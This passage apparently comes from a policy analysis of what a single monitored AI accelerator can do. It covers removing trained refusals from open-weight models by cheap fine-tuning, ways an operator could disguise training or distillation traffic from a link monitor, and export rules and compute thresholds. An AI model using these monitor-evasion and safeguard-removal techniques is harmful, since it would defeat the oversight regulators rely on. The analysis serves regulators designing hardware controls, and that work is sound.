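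*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes a project that used reinforcement learning to substantially improve the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about $9. Larger models also fit on one accelerator, though the package must hold the KV cache for the model's attempts as well as the training state. *What Broke & Why* puts the 4-bit weights of Qwen3 30B-A3B at about 18 GB, which leaves about 62 GB of an 80 GB card for both. In *SRPO* (2026), rank-128 adapters reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on a mathematics competition while using about a third of the memory.

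The traffic resembles that of ordinary use of the model. If the 70-billion-parameter model wrote 320,000 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, and the CPU scored them, about 1.3 GB of text would leave the accelerator. A monitor that recorded only sizes and times could easily mistake this traffic for that of a chat service that pauses occasionally. If the accelerator also scored the attempts, only the problems would have to cross the link.

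Such a run takes longer than training on existing text. At the earlier example's rate of 3,000 tokens a second, generating the attempts would take 30 hours, and training on them another 25. The total is a little over two days, which is still short enough for one person with a rented accelerator.

### Removing refusals

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. The developer of a closed model can also filter questions and answers and ban users. An open-weight model on a private accelerator has only its trained refusals, and the operator can remove them by fine-tuning.

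*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the studies that demonstrated this in 2023 and 2024. In one, Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Qi and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material can weaken refusals, so an operator may weaken them by accident.

Removing refusals has not become much harder since. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that AISI confirmed in 2025 that protections against tampering were still insufficient and that fine-tuning could remove safeguards within minutes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Closed models are also vulnerable if the company lets customers fine-tune them, but the company can inspect the training data and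 shut down the fine-tuned model.

The procedure doesn't have to make the model less capable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it made a version with the refusals removed. That version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept the original's scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI used its own training system, and a less skilled team might damage the model more.

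A regulator should therefore judge an open-weight model by what it can do and mostly disregard its refusals. Removing them doesn't require unusual hardware, and many users don't need to do any training because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, "uncensored" versions of many open models are already available to download. A monitor that caught every fine-tuning run would miss someone who loaded one of these versions.

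A monitor might recognise such versions from the weight load. If a rank-16 adapter has been merged into a model, subtracting a published weight matrix from the loaded one gives a matrix of rank at most 16, apart from rounding error. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, also found that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with visibly different structures. A monitor with access to unencrypted weights could look for such signs, but they would only show that someone had changed the model, and a hospital's adapter for medical notes would leave much the same signs.

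### Adding dangerous abilities

A model without refusals can only provide information it has already learned. The evidence suggests that teaching it new dangerous information is much harder than removing its refusals. The operator needs suitable training material and enough expertise to recognise it, as well as computing power.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b is the most thorough public attempt to measure how much capability further training could add. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and computer security. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for GPU time, but without the means to develop such a model from scratch.

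The model's results in biology improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. It still scored below o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, on three of four internal benchmarks, and one point above it on the fourth. Human experts were still better at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In separate tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model. It also remained below o3 in computer security.

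OpenAI had judged that o3 fell short of its "High" level, at which a model would give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. It had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but SecureBio's tests make the conclusion more credible. The comparison with other open models probably favours gpt-oss, because those models didn't receive the same extra training.

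The budget puts the experiment far beyond one accelerator. At about $3 an hour, a million dollars would rent a single H100 for 38 years. An operator who had one for a month would get roughly 0.2% of that computing time. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of the training material probably took more expertise than a beginner would have.

Small runs may still improve a model. gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted improvements. Other models may have more left to gain, as GLM-5.2 did, though Zhipu had the resources of a large developer. An adapter could also store 0.4 billion bits (50 MB) of new information, which is more than the text of a small specialist library. The main difficulty is probably finding the right material, and a link monitor has no effect on that.

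Fine-tuning also starts from whatever model is available. If an open-weight model already has the dangerous knowledge, an hour of fine-tuning on one accelerator could be enough to expose it. Most of the risk therefore depends on what developers put into the original model before it reaches the monitored accelerator.

### Filtering the original training data

One defence is to leave dangerous material out of the original training. Removing the refusals would then expose much less.

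OpenAI tried a mild version with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and roughly halving the text from several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities whose biology data hadn't been reduced in the same way. After both models had lost their refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. The reduction had no clear effect, perhaps because half of a large dataset is still enough to learn from. Stricter filtering could work better.

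A determined operator can also try to put back what the developer removed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes filtering as insufficient on its own because fine-tuning can partly restore the missing abilities. But filtering leaves the operator with the difficult task of teaching the model new knowledge instead of removing refusals. A filter may therefore be worth having even if someone could eventually undo it.

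Researchers are also trying to make models resist fine-tuning. One technique described in the biosecurity review reshapes the weights of genetic-sequence models so that both LoRA and full fine-tuning are less effective at restoring restricted abilities, while the model initially behaves as before. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* names resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a central goal for open-weight models. It adds that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate how badly a model could behave after realistic tampering.

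A short test can easily make such a defence look stronger than it is. In a month, an accelerator running at 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second could do low-rank fine-tuning of the 70-billion-parameter model on about 9 billion tokens, 900 times as many as in the one-hour example. To stop a patient operator with a single accelerator, a defence would have to withstand training on that scale, including repeated attempts with different methods.

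## Training small models from scratch on one accelerator

An operator can also train a new model from random weights instead of adapting an existing one. Every weight then needs the full 16 bytes of memory, but on a single accelerator, time is usually a tighter limit than memory.

### What a month of training can produce

Each token takes about six FLOP per parameter, as in full fine-tuning, so the total for a training run is

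C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (2026), for example, uses this formula to estimate 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for a model with 303 million parameters and 3.3 billion tokens of text. At 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second, one accelerator could do that in 100 minutes.

A month at the same speed gives 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the operator can use for a larger model or more text. A common rule of thumb, from 2022 DeepMind research, is that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. With D = 20N, the formula becomes C = 120N². A month is then enough to train a model of about 4.7 billion parameters on 93 billion tokens, roughly the text of 700,000 novels.

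Training time grows with the square of N, so a model twice as large takes four times as long to train. The next table gives the training time for the largest model that fits in each package, assuming 20 tokens per parameter and 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

| HBM in the package | Largest model that fits | Time to train it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 5 billion parameters | 35 days |
| 141 GB | 9 billion | 16 weeks |
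| 192 GB | 12 billion | 200 days |
| 288 GB | 18 billion | 1.2 years |
| 432 GB | 27 billion | 2.8 years |

A year of training gives about 3 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train a model with 16 billion parameters, which is close to the largest that fits in the memory of a 288 GB package. A run of 10²³ FLOP would take about three years, 10²⁵ FLOP over 300 years, and 10²⁶ FLOP over 3,000 years.

### Published runs on small budgets

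Several recent projects trained models of about this size. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) taught small models to use a search engine as part of their original training. Their largest models had 3.3 billion parameters, and training each one on 99.8 billion tokens took 2.35 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula gives a lower figure, 2.0 × 10²¹, because it leaves out the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones.

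The team used 16 B200s and spent 2,240 accelerator-hours training a set of eight models. Each B200 averaged about 0.8 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second. At that rate, a single B200 would have needed about 35 days to train a 3.3-billion-parameter model, so the assumed speed is slightly optimistic for a B200.

The speed assumed in the example is far too optimistic for an H100 running less efficient software. *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) reports about 2,200 H100-hours to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. That is three months on one accelerator, at 0.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At that speed, the one-month run in the example would take five months.

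*L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes training a model with 135 million parameters on 10 billion tokens using a single Nvidia L20, a GPU much slower than an H100. The run took about 72 hours. In later short tests, better settings raised the speed from about 38,500 to 49,000 tokens a second, roughly half the card's theoretical maximum.

Training a small model is also affordable. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The project's $5,000 budget covered the main training run as well as later training, testing and a failed launch. By the formula, the main run took 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about nine days at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

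### Faster arithmetic and better methods

Ponkshe and colleagues used 16-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's newest accelerators are much faster with smaller number formats, and the next table shows what would happen if an operator could use half of Rubin's rated speed.

| Useful speed | Model trained in a month | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | 4.7 billion parameters | 3.2 years | 317 years |
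| 2 × 10¹⁵ (half of Rubin's 16-bit rating) | 6.6 billion | 1.6 years | 158 years |
| 17.5 × 10¹⁵ (half of its 4-bit rating) | 19 billion | 66 days | 18 years |

The last row is probably far beyond what anyone could achieve today, because some steps of training need more precise numbers and, as the arithmetic gets faster, the accelerator spends more of its time waiting for data from HBM. But it shows where the limits on time and memory would meet. A model with 19 billion parameters needs about 300 GB at the usual precision, so memory would limit the operator to a slightly smaller model than time would.

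Better training methods could matter more than faster arithmetic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. If an ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, it would come within reach of a one-year run on one accelerator after about five years at the slow rate, or 17 months at the fast rate. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks controlling AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single gaming card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

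A range that wide is hard to plan with, and some of the improvements may help only large runs. Evidence from small models is also easy to misread. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) compared over 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year, but warned that developers may have tuned some of the models to the benchmarks.

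A small model can still take a lot of computation to train. SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or more than six years on one accelerator. That is about 6,700 times as much computation as Ponkshe and colleagues used for their smallest model trained on general web text, which had 400 million parameters. Developers of small models often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra training makes the model better without making it slower to run.

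In the same comparison, the 400-million-parameter model, which one accelerator could train in about nine hours, answered factual questions better on average than SmolLM3. However, unlike SmolLM3, it could look up answers with a search engine. Search reduces the number of facts a small model has to store, but the result is weak evidence of how well such a model would handle tasks that need long reasoning.

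### What the run sends over the links

In inference, the weight load was the hardest part of the trace for an operator to remove. A training run from scratch has no weight load, because the CPU sends a short command and the accelerator fills its own memory with random initial weights.

| Data in the one-month run | Direction | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | none | 0 |
| Training text | in | 370 GB, or about 140 KB/s |
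| Finished weights at 16 bits | out | 9 GB |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, the accelerator trains on about 36,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each. This is 12 times as much data as the chat service in the earlier example sends out, but still a tiny share of what PCIe can carry. The rate also doesn't distinguish training from other work. For a given model, reading a token takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it, so a model with 14 billion parameters that sorted documents into categories could take in text at the same rate.

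An operator can also send all the text at the start. Ponkshe and colleagues used a vocabulary of 49,156 entries, small enough to store each token in 2 bytes. With a vocabulary that size, the month's text shrinks to 186 GB. The training state takes about 75 GB, so both fit in a 288 GB package with 27 GB left for activations. The text could cross the link in about three seconds, and a monitor that recorded only sizes could easily misidentify it as the weights of a 93-billion-parameter model. Repeating text reduces link traffic further. One of the team's smaller models trained on the same 8.4 billion tokens four times, and text kept in HBM would have had to cross the link only once.

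The commands still repeat in a cycle. If the operator updates the weights after every million or so tokens, as Ponkshe and colleagues did, an update happens about every 29 seconds, or nearly 90,000 times in the month. The accelerator has to process each million tokens in smaller pieces, so there may be shorter cycles within the longer one. A persistent kernel that managed the whole run could remove most of these commands, just as it can in inference.

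Backups may be the most conspicuous traffic. To resume after a power cut, the operator needs the 32-bit weights and both optimizer averages, which together take 56 GB in this example. A daily backup would send 1.7 TB out of the accelerator in a month, far more than the finished model. An operator who wanted to avoid notice could save only the 16-bit weights occasionally and accept a rougher restart, or save nothing and risk losing weeks of work.

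The finished weights could leave the accelerator in a fraction of a second, or over nine days if sent at the rate of the chat service's replies. They could also stay on the accelerator, as a merged adapter can.

An accelerator that runs at full power for a month without ever having received a model must be doing something other than ordinary inference. This clue is harder to hide from a monitor that has recorded the link since the accelerator was switched on, although the operator could load an unneeded model first and then overwrite it.

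Limiting the speed of the links would not prevent a training run on one accelerator. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest restricting the data that can enter and leave a group of accelerators, so that the group could answer users but not exchange gradients with other groups. This could work well against a training run spread over many groups, but a single accelerator keeps its gradients in its own memory and needs little more from outside than a stream of text.

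### What is worth training from scratch

Few people would train a general chat model this way, because they can download a better one for free and change its behaviour with an hour of low-rank fine-tuning. A month of training from scratch makes more sense for a specialised model that nobody has published, or that its developers have kept private.

Some harmful specialised models are very small. Puri cites experiments in which people recognised fake images of faces only about 60% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although the model that made them had fewer than a billion parameters. Listeners did about as well at recognising artificial speech from a collection that included output from a model with fewer than 10 million parameters. Models of this size need very little of a modern accelerator's capacity, and operators can often download them instead of training them.

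Puri also found that several harmful campaigns, including voice-cloning fraud and disinformation, each needed less computation than any of the ordinary workloads in the comparison, such as transcribing phone calls or predicting protein structures. A regulator therefore can't identify harmful uses by looking for the largest amounts of computation.

### Biological models

Biological models may be a more serious concern. They are trained on data such as protein or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and researchers use them to design medicines and predict how biological molecules behave. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an expert assessment of 57 leading tools that RAND carried out with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The experts rated 13 tools as a high concern for misuse and another 15 as needing case-by-case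 review. These ratings are judgements about what someone could do with a tool and don't measure how much easier it would make an attack.

Many biological AI models are small enough for one accelerator. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models, most of which have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. Where developers reported enough to estimate the training computation, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. An accelerator running at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would take between 100 seconds and 32 years to train these models, and a month is well within that range. The largest biological training runs used about a hundredth of the computation used to train frontier language models.

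The most specialised models tend to need less computation to train. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models, which learn general patterns from sequences, took about ten times as much computation to train as the largest models built to predict particular properties of proteins. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* reports that purpose-built tools continued to beat large biological models on specific tasks, and that the large models still struggled with cases unlike their training data.

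Villalobos and Atanasov (2025), in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that the computation used to train biological models rose quickly from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly afterwards. If that continues while accelerators keep getting faster, a growing share of these models will be trainable on a single accelerator. Rules based on the size of a training run may miss them. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a US order from 2023, since revoked, required developers to report such models only if training used more than 10²³ operations, which would take one accelerator about three years.

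But Epoch AI thinks progress in these models depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computation, and that computation might matter even less for misuse. An operator with an accelerator and no suitable data would gain little from a month of training. The operator would also need laboratory skill, because a model's output is only a prediction until someone tests it.

Some developers of biological models filter out sensitive training data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without such data. Filtering reduced the targeted ability and did little damage to others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

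The protection did not last when the team fine-tuned the models. Restoring the lost ability in even the largest model cost less than $80 in rented computing time. It took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than half a percent of the roughly 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP used in the original training, as estimated by the 6ND formula. An earlier study, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), also concluded that the protection from omitting data may not withstand later fine-tuning.

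These costs leave out finding and preparing suitable data. The tests also measured how well the models made predictions, not their ability to cause harm, and the team trained only one model for each combination of size and data. Still, the result suggests that training from scratch is the harder way to get a dangerous biological model. An operator who starts from published weights can finish within a day.

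Maiwald and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that their models needed relevant data and didn't work out the missing material from the rest. Controlling access to the most sensitive data could therefore help, whether an operator fine-tunes a model or trains a new one, and would work without a monitor on the accelerator. Epoch AI found safeguards of any kind documented for only 1.4% of biological models other than large language models.

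### General ability takes far larger runs

The open-weight models described earlier got their hacking and programming abilities from much larger training runs. DeepSeek's V3 run, for example, would have taken one H800 about 314 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that training computation correlates with what models can do, and projects that 165 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The one-month run uses about a four-thousandth of that amount.

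There is no sharp line below which a general model becomes harmless, and the correlation is loose. But with a gap this large, someone who trains a general language model on one accelerator for a month will almost certainly get a much weaker model than they could have downloaded. Barnett argues that because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and only a few to run, preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing it afterwards.

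### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher, so the student benefits from somebody else's large training run. In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. In another, the student also trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they show how plausible each alternative token was.

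*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) lists distillation among the techniques that can make a model more capable while saving training computation. The student's total excludes the FLOP used to train the teacher, so judging the student by that total can underestimate its capability.

A large teacher model can be useful even if it labels only a tiny share of the data. Ponkshe and colleagues had GLM-5.2 mark places in about 10,000 encyclopedia articles where a search would be useful, then used the result to fine-tune a small open model. The small model then marked tens of billions of tokens of training text in the same way.

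Having the teacher write all the text is much slower. At 3,000 tokens a second, the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would take almost a year to write 93 billion tokens on one accelerator. An operator would need many accelerators or text that others had already generated. Teacher-written text is more practical in smaller amounts, perhaps in a final stage of training or to fine-tune an existing model.

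Traffic depends on where the teacher runs. If it runs elsewhere and sends only text, the link carries the same 140 KB/s as before. If it instead sends a probability for each of 128,000 possible tokens, at 2 bytes each, the traffic rises to about 9 GB/s, which a monitor would easily notice. The operator could avoid most of that traffic by sending probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

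The teacher can also run inside the same package. Qwen3 30B-A3B takes about 17 GB at 4 bits, so it fits beside the 75 GB of training state in a package with at least 141 GB of memory. It uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, so calculating its probabilities for the training text would add about a fifth to the arithmetic. Loading the 17 GB of weights would look like loading them just to run Qwen3, and the probabilities would never reach a link.

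However, anyone who can run the teacher has little reason to spend a month on a weaker copy. The student might be useful on a phone, or for hiding where a model came from, since its weights wouldn't match any published ones. Distillation matters more when the teacher is a closed model that the operator can reach only over the internet. The company that runs the teacher then has a record of every request, so it is much more likely to notice the distillation than a monitor on the student's accelerator.

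## Many separate accelerators, and rules that count links, chips or operations

An operator who needs more output than one accelerator can produce doesn't always have to connect several. Many large AI workloads consist of thousands of small, independent jobs, each of which can run inside its own package. The monitor on each accelerator would then record no more than if that accelerator were working alone, however large the whole operation is.

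### Work that divides into separate jobs

A chat service is the simplest case. Each accelerator has its own copy of the model, and an ordinary program on a CPU sends every new conversation to a copy with room for it. The copies don't need to communicate with one another, and if one fails, the rest keep running.

Agents can run on separate accelerators in the same way, because the model processes each agent's work as one long conversation. Agents working on the same project may exchange messages or files, but these are mostly text, which is much smaller than the data that accelerators exchange in training.

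Developers also use models to write synthetic data, which is text for training other models. Each document is a separate job, and the developers only have to collect the results.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. Accelerators can generate trial answers independently, but the trainer updates the model after each batch, and every accelerator needs the new version before it starts the next one. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, full fine-tuning means sending 140 GB to each accelerator per update. With low-rank fine-tuning, the trainer sends only the adapter, which is 0.4 GB at rank 16 and 26 MB at rank 1, so the training is much easier to spread over accelerators with slow connections.

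### What 1,000 separate accelerators produce

In the earlier example, one accelerator running a 70-billion-parameter model serves 100 conversations and produces 3,000 tokens a second. Without links between them, output grows in proportion to the number of accelerators.

| | One accelerator | 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Tokens a day | 259 million | 259 billion |
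| Conversations or agents at once | 100 | 100,000 |
| Output over the host links | 12 KB/s | 12 MB/s |
| Traffic between accelerators | none | none |

The daily output is as much text as two million novels. Sending all of it out of the building would take 96 megabits a second, which a home fibre connection can carry. Renting the accelerators at $3 an hour each would cost $72,000 a day.

Using many accelerators at once shortens some of the earlier estimates a great deal. One accelerator would need almost a year to write 93 billion tokens of training text, but 1,000 could do it in under nine hours. The 320,000 trial answers that took 30 hours on one accelerator would take about two minutes on 1,000, if the trainer didn't have to update the model along the way.

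More copies don't make any single job faster, but they allow more attempts in the same time, as with the browser exploits. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.001, then 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. At eight hours per attempt, one accelerator would take 11 months to run them all, while 1,000 accelerators working in parallel would take eight hours.

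The formula overestimates success on many real tasks because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. GLM-5.3 never completed 10 of the 13 simulated attacks in Irregular's test, and running more copies might not have helped.

A regulator who compared records from many link monitors could still estimate how many copies of the model were running, which one monitor can't show. Every copy has to enter its accelerator's package, so 1,000 host-link monitors would each record a 140 GB load. The regulator could also confirm that the copies were the same model if the monitors could read the weights. Both require a monitor on every accelerator and an agreement to pool the records.

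### Why training needs links

Training is harder to split up this way. In the most common arrangement, data-parallel training, several groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different text. They have to average their gradients before the next step, or the copies would diverge and the operator would end up with many poorly trained models instead of one good one.

Scher and Thiergart compare the traffic from training and from reading prompts for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta trained in groups of 128 H100s. The gradients are about 812 GB at 16 bits, and a training step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each group has to send and receive 131 GB/s. If the same 128 accelerators only read users' prompts, about 85 KB/s of tokens would come in. The gradients need about 1.5 million times as much traffic.

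Researchers have reduced this traffic considerably by letting each group train on its own for many steps before it shares the accumulated changes. In early tests with a model of 150 million parameters, groups could take 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality, but a later test with 1.1 billion parameters did somewhat worse. Another method compresses the gradients, in one case by a factor of 117. Scher and Thiergart guessed in 2024 that combining the two methods could reduce traffic 10,000-fold, though they had no test of the combination at scale. Each group of 128 would still need about 13 MB/s, some 150 times the traffic for prompts.

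More recent reviews describe smaller reductions with more confidence. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed a hundredth of the usual interconnect bandwidth, but also cites a judgement that nobody knows how far such methods can keep up with the frontier. Barnett notes that both leading AI companies and smaller groups were still publishing improvements in 2026. Ansari thinks that if this continues, regulators could within a decade be unable to detect frontier training from its physical traces.

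These methods help less when each group is a single accelerator, because every group normally has to hold the whole model and its training state. That limits a 288 GB package to 18 billion parameters. A thousand such accelerators could train a model of that size much faster than one, but they couldn't train a much larger model without splitting it between packages, which would again require heavy traffic between them. Scher and Thiergart calculated that a very large model split by layers among 128 groups would process only 12.5 tokens a second if each group's connection carried 125 KB/s. Meta's run processed about 2.6 million tokens a second.

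Barnett mentions limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters as one response to low-communication training. Such a limit would also restrict which trained models those clusters could run, because a model has to fit in their memory. Most existing and proposed rules count something other than memory.

### Export rules based on links and memory speed

The US export rule of October 2022 required a licence to export chips to China if they combined high processing performance with a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s. That rate included connections to other chips but not to the accelerator's own memory.

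This was a reasonable way to identify chips for large training runs, but it hardly affected work inside one package. The chat service in the example sends out 12 KB/s, one fifty-millionth of the limit. Nvidia responded with the H800, which has slower links than the H100 but the same amount of memory, so a model that fits in an H100 also fits in an H800 and runs about as fast. DeepSeek's V3 run showed that the slower links didn't prevent large runs either.

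In October 2023, the US government dropped the transfer-rate criterion. According to Scher and Thiergart, the newer rules use a chip's total performance, its performance density (performance relative to chip area) and whether the seller markets it for data centres. These criteria make it harder to get round the rules by slowing the links, and they restrict training on a single accelerator as well as on many.

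The rules were less effective against inference. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about a seventh of the H100's 16-bit speed, but it has 96 GB of memory and can read it at about 4 TB/s. The speed of generating text for a few users depends mostly on how fast the accelerator can read the weights. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 38 GB, which the H20 can read in under 10 milliseconds and the H100 in about 13. The H20 is therefore slightly faster for private use of that model, but it would take several times as long as an H100 to complete the month-long training run in the earlier example.

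In April 2025, the US government required a licence for the H20 and for other chips that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. A January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case licences for chips in the H200's class also set a limit on memory bandwidth. Of these criteria, memory bandwidth most directly affects how fast a single package can generate text.

Slower memory only delays the work. If an accelerator reads its weights at half the speed, each user waits twice as long for a reply, but the operator can make up the lost output by adding a second accelerator with no link to the first. Export rules mainly affect how many good accelerators a country has. After a sale that complies with them, the buyer can run any model that fits in the accelerator's memory.

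### Fixed sets and limits on connections

Other proposals would restrict how accelerators can be connected after they are sold. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe two versions. One is the fixed set, in which the manufacturer or operator assembles a group of accelerators that can exchange data quickly with one another but only very slowly with anything outside the group. The accelerators check for unauthorised changes and stop working if they find any.

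The second version is an adjustable cap. Each accelerator has a cryptographic identity, which it proves to another accelerator before they exchange data. It connects to no more partners than its cap allows, and only an authorised body such as a regulator can change the cap. This suits real data centres better, because accelerators fail regularly and operators have to replace them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how large a set should be and how much outside traffic it should have.

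If a regulator allowed accelerators no partners at all, the 70-billion-parameter model, low-rank fine-tuning and the month-long training run would all run exactly as before. A thousand accelerators could serve 100,000 conversations without breaking this rule.

A limit on outside traffic could have more effect, depending on how many accelerators share it. Scher and Thiergart suggest, as an illustration, a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second in each direction for a group of 128. If each accelerator ran its own copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, the group would produce 1.5 MB/s at 4 bytes per token, 12 times the limit. The operator would have to compress the text or run fewer copies. The same limit on a single accelerator would allow about ten times the example's output.

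This restriction would affect a legitimate chat service as much as a harmful one. Scher and Thiergart also acknowledge that their limit would make loading the weights impractical, since the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 75 days to load. They propose fully opening the connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Images and video might not fit within the limit.

Fixed sets provide a strong guarantee that an accelerator that can't exchange gradients with any other can't be part of a larger data-parallel training run, whatever its operator claims about the work. Scher and Thiergart point out that this avoids a weakness of declared workloads, where an operator might hide extra computation inside an inefficient program. The guarantee covers only the size of a joint training run, so separate accelerators could still write training data for a later run. Scher and Thiergart say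 this could become important if producing such data takes most of the computation.

### Exemptions for small numbers of chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states ban groups of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors at the monitored facilities could check how operators used larger groups. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

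A single accelerator is far below the limit. A full group of 16 H100s can run 16 separate copies of the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and produce about 4 billion tokens a day. The group's 1,280 GB of memory could instead hold two copies of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, whose 4-bit weights take 540 GB, but each copy would need links between several accelerators.

The limit also depends on how the parties define an H100-equivalent. If they went by 16-bit arithmetic alone, more than 100 H20s would count as 16 H100s. Together, those H20s would have over 10 TB of memory, and each could generate text for a single user at least as fast as an H100. To cover inference as well, the definition would have to include memory capacity and bandwidth.

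Scher and colleagues' agreement is meant to prevent the development of superintelligence, and it explicitly preserves access to current AI applications. Leaving a few accelerators unmonitored makes sense for that purpose, but it would be much harder to defend in a rule against cyber attacks or fraud.

### Thresholds for training computation

Several rules apply to the total computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring by authorities, and runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

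They give several reasons for such low figures. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low. Many models near the frontier are only slightly above the upper limit, including gpt-oss-120b at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training methods also keep improving, so the same amount of computation can train a more capable model.

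The next table shows how long it would take to reach each limit at 10¹⁵ useful FLOP a second per accelerator. The times for more than one accelerator apply only if they can all work on the same run without losing speed, which separate accelerators generally can't.

| Training computation | One accelerator | 16 accelerators | 1,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (approval, proposed) | 116 days | 7 days | 3 hours |
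| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban, proposed) | 32 years | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | 317 years | 20 years | 116 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (former US order) | 3,200 years | 200 years | 3 years |

The month-long training run on one accelerator uses 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a quarter of the lowest limit. The low-rank fine-tuning run in the earlier example uses 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of that limit.

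Fine-tuning makes it hard to decide which computation to count. If a regulator counts only the new computation, an operator can change a downloaded model many times without coming near any of these limits, so nearly all fine-tuning is missed. If the total includes the original training, a modified copy of gpt-oss-120b is above Scher and colleagues' upper limit before the operator begins. The operator's own work would add less than a millionth to that total, so the result is the same for a harmless adapter as for a dangerous one.

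Inference counts towards a training total only if its output becomes training data, and it can then add more operations than the training does. Generating 93 billion tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Training a 4.7-billion-parameter model on them takes 2.6 × 10²¹, a fifth as much. The training alone is below the limit for approval, but including the inference puts the total above it. To count this inference, a regulator would need a record tracing the text back to the accelerators that generated it.

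### How flexHEG would count operations

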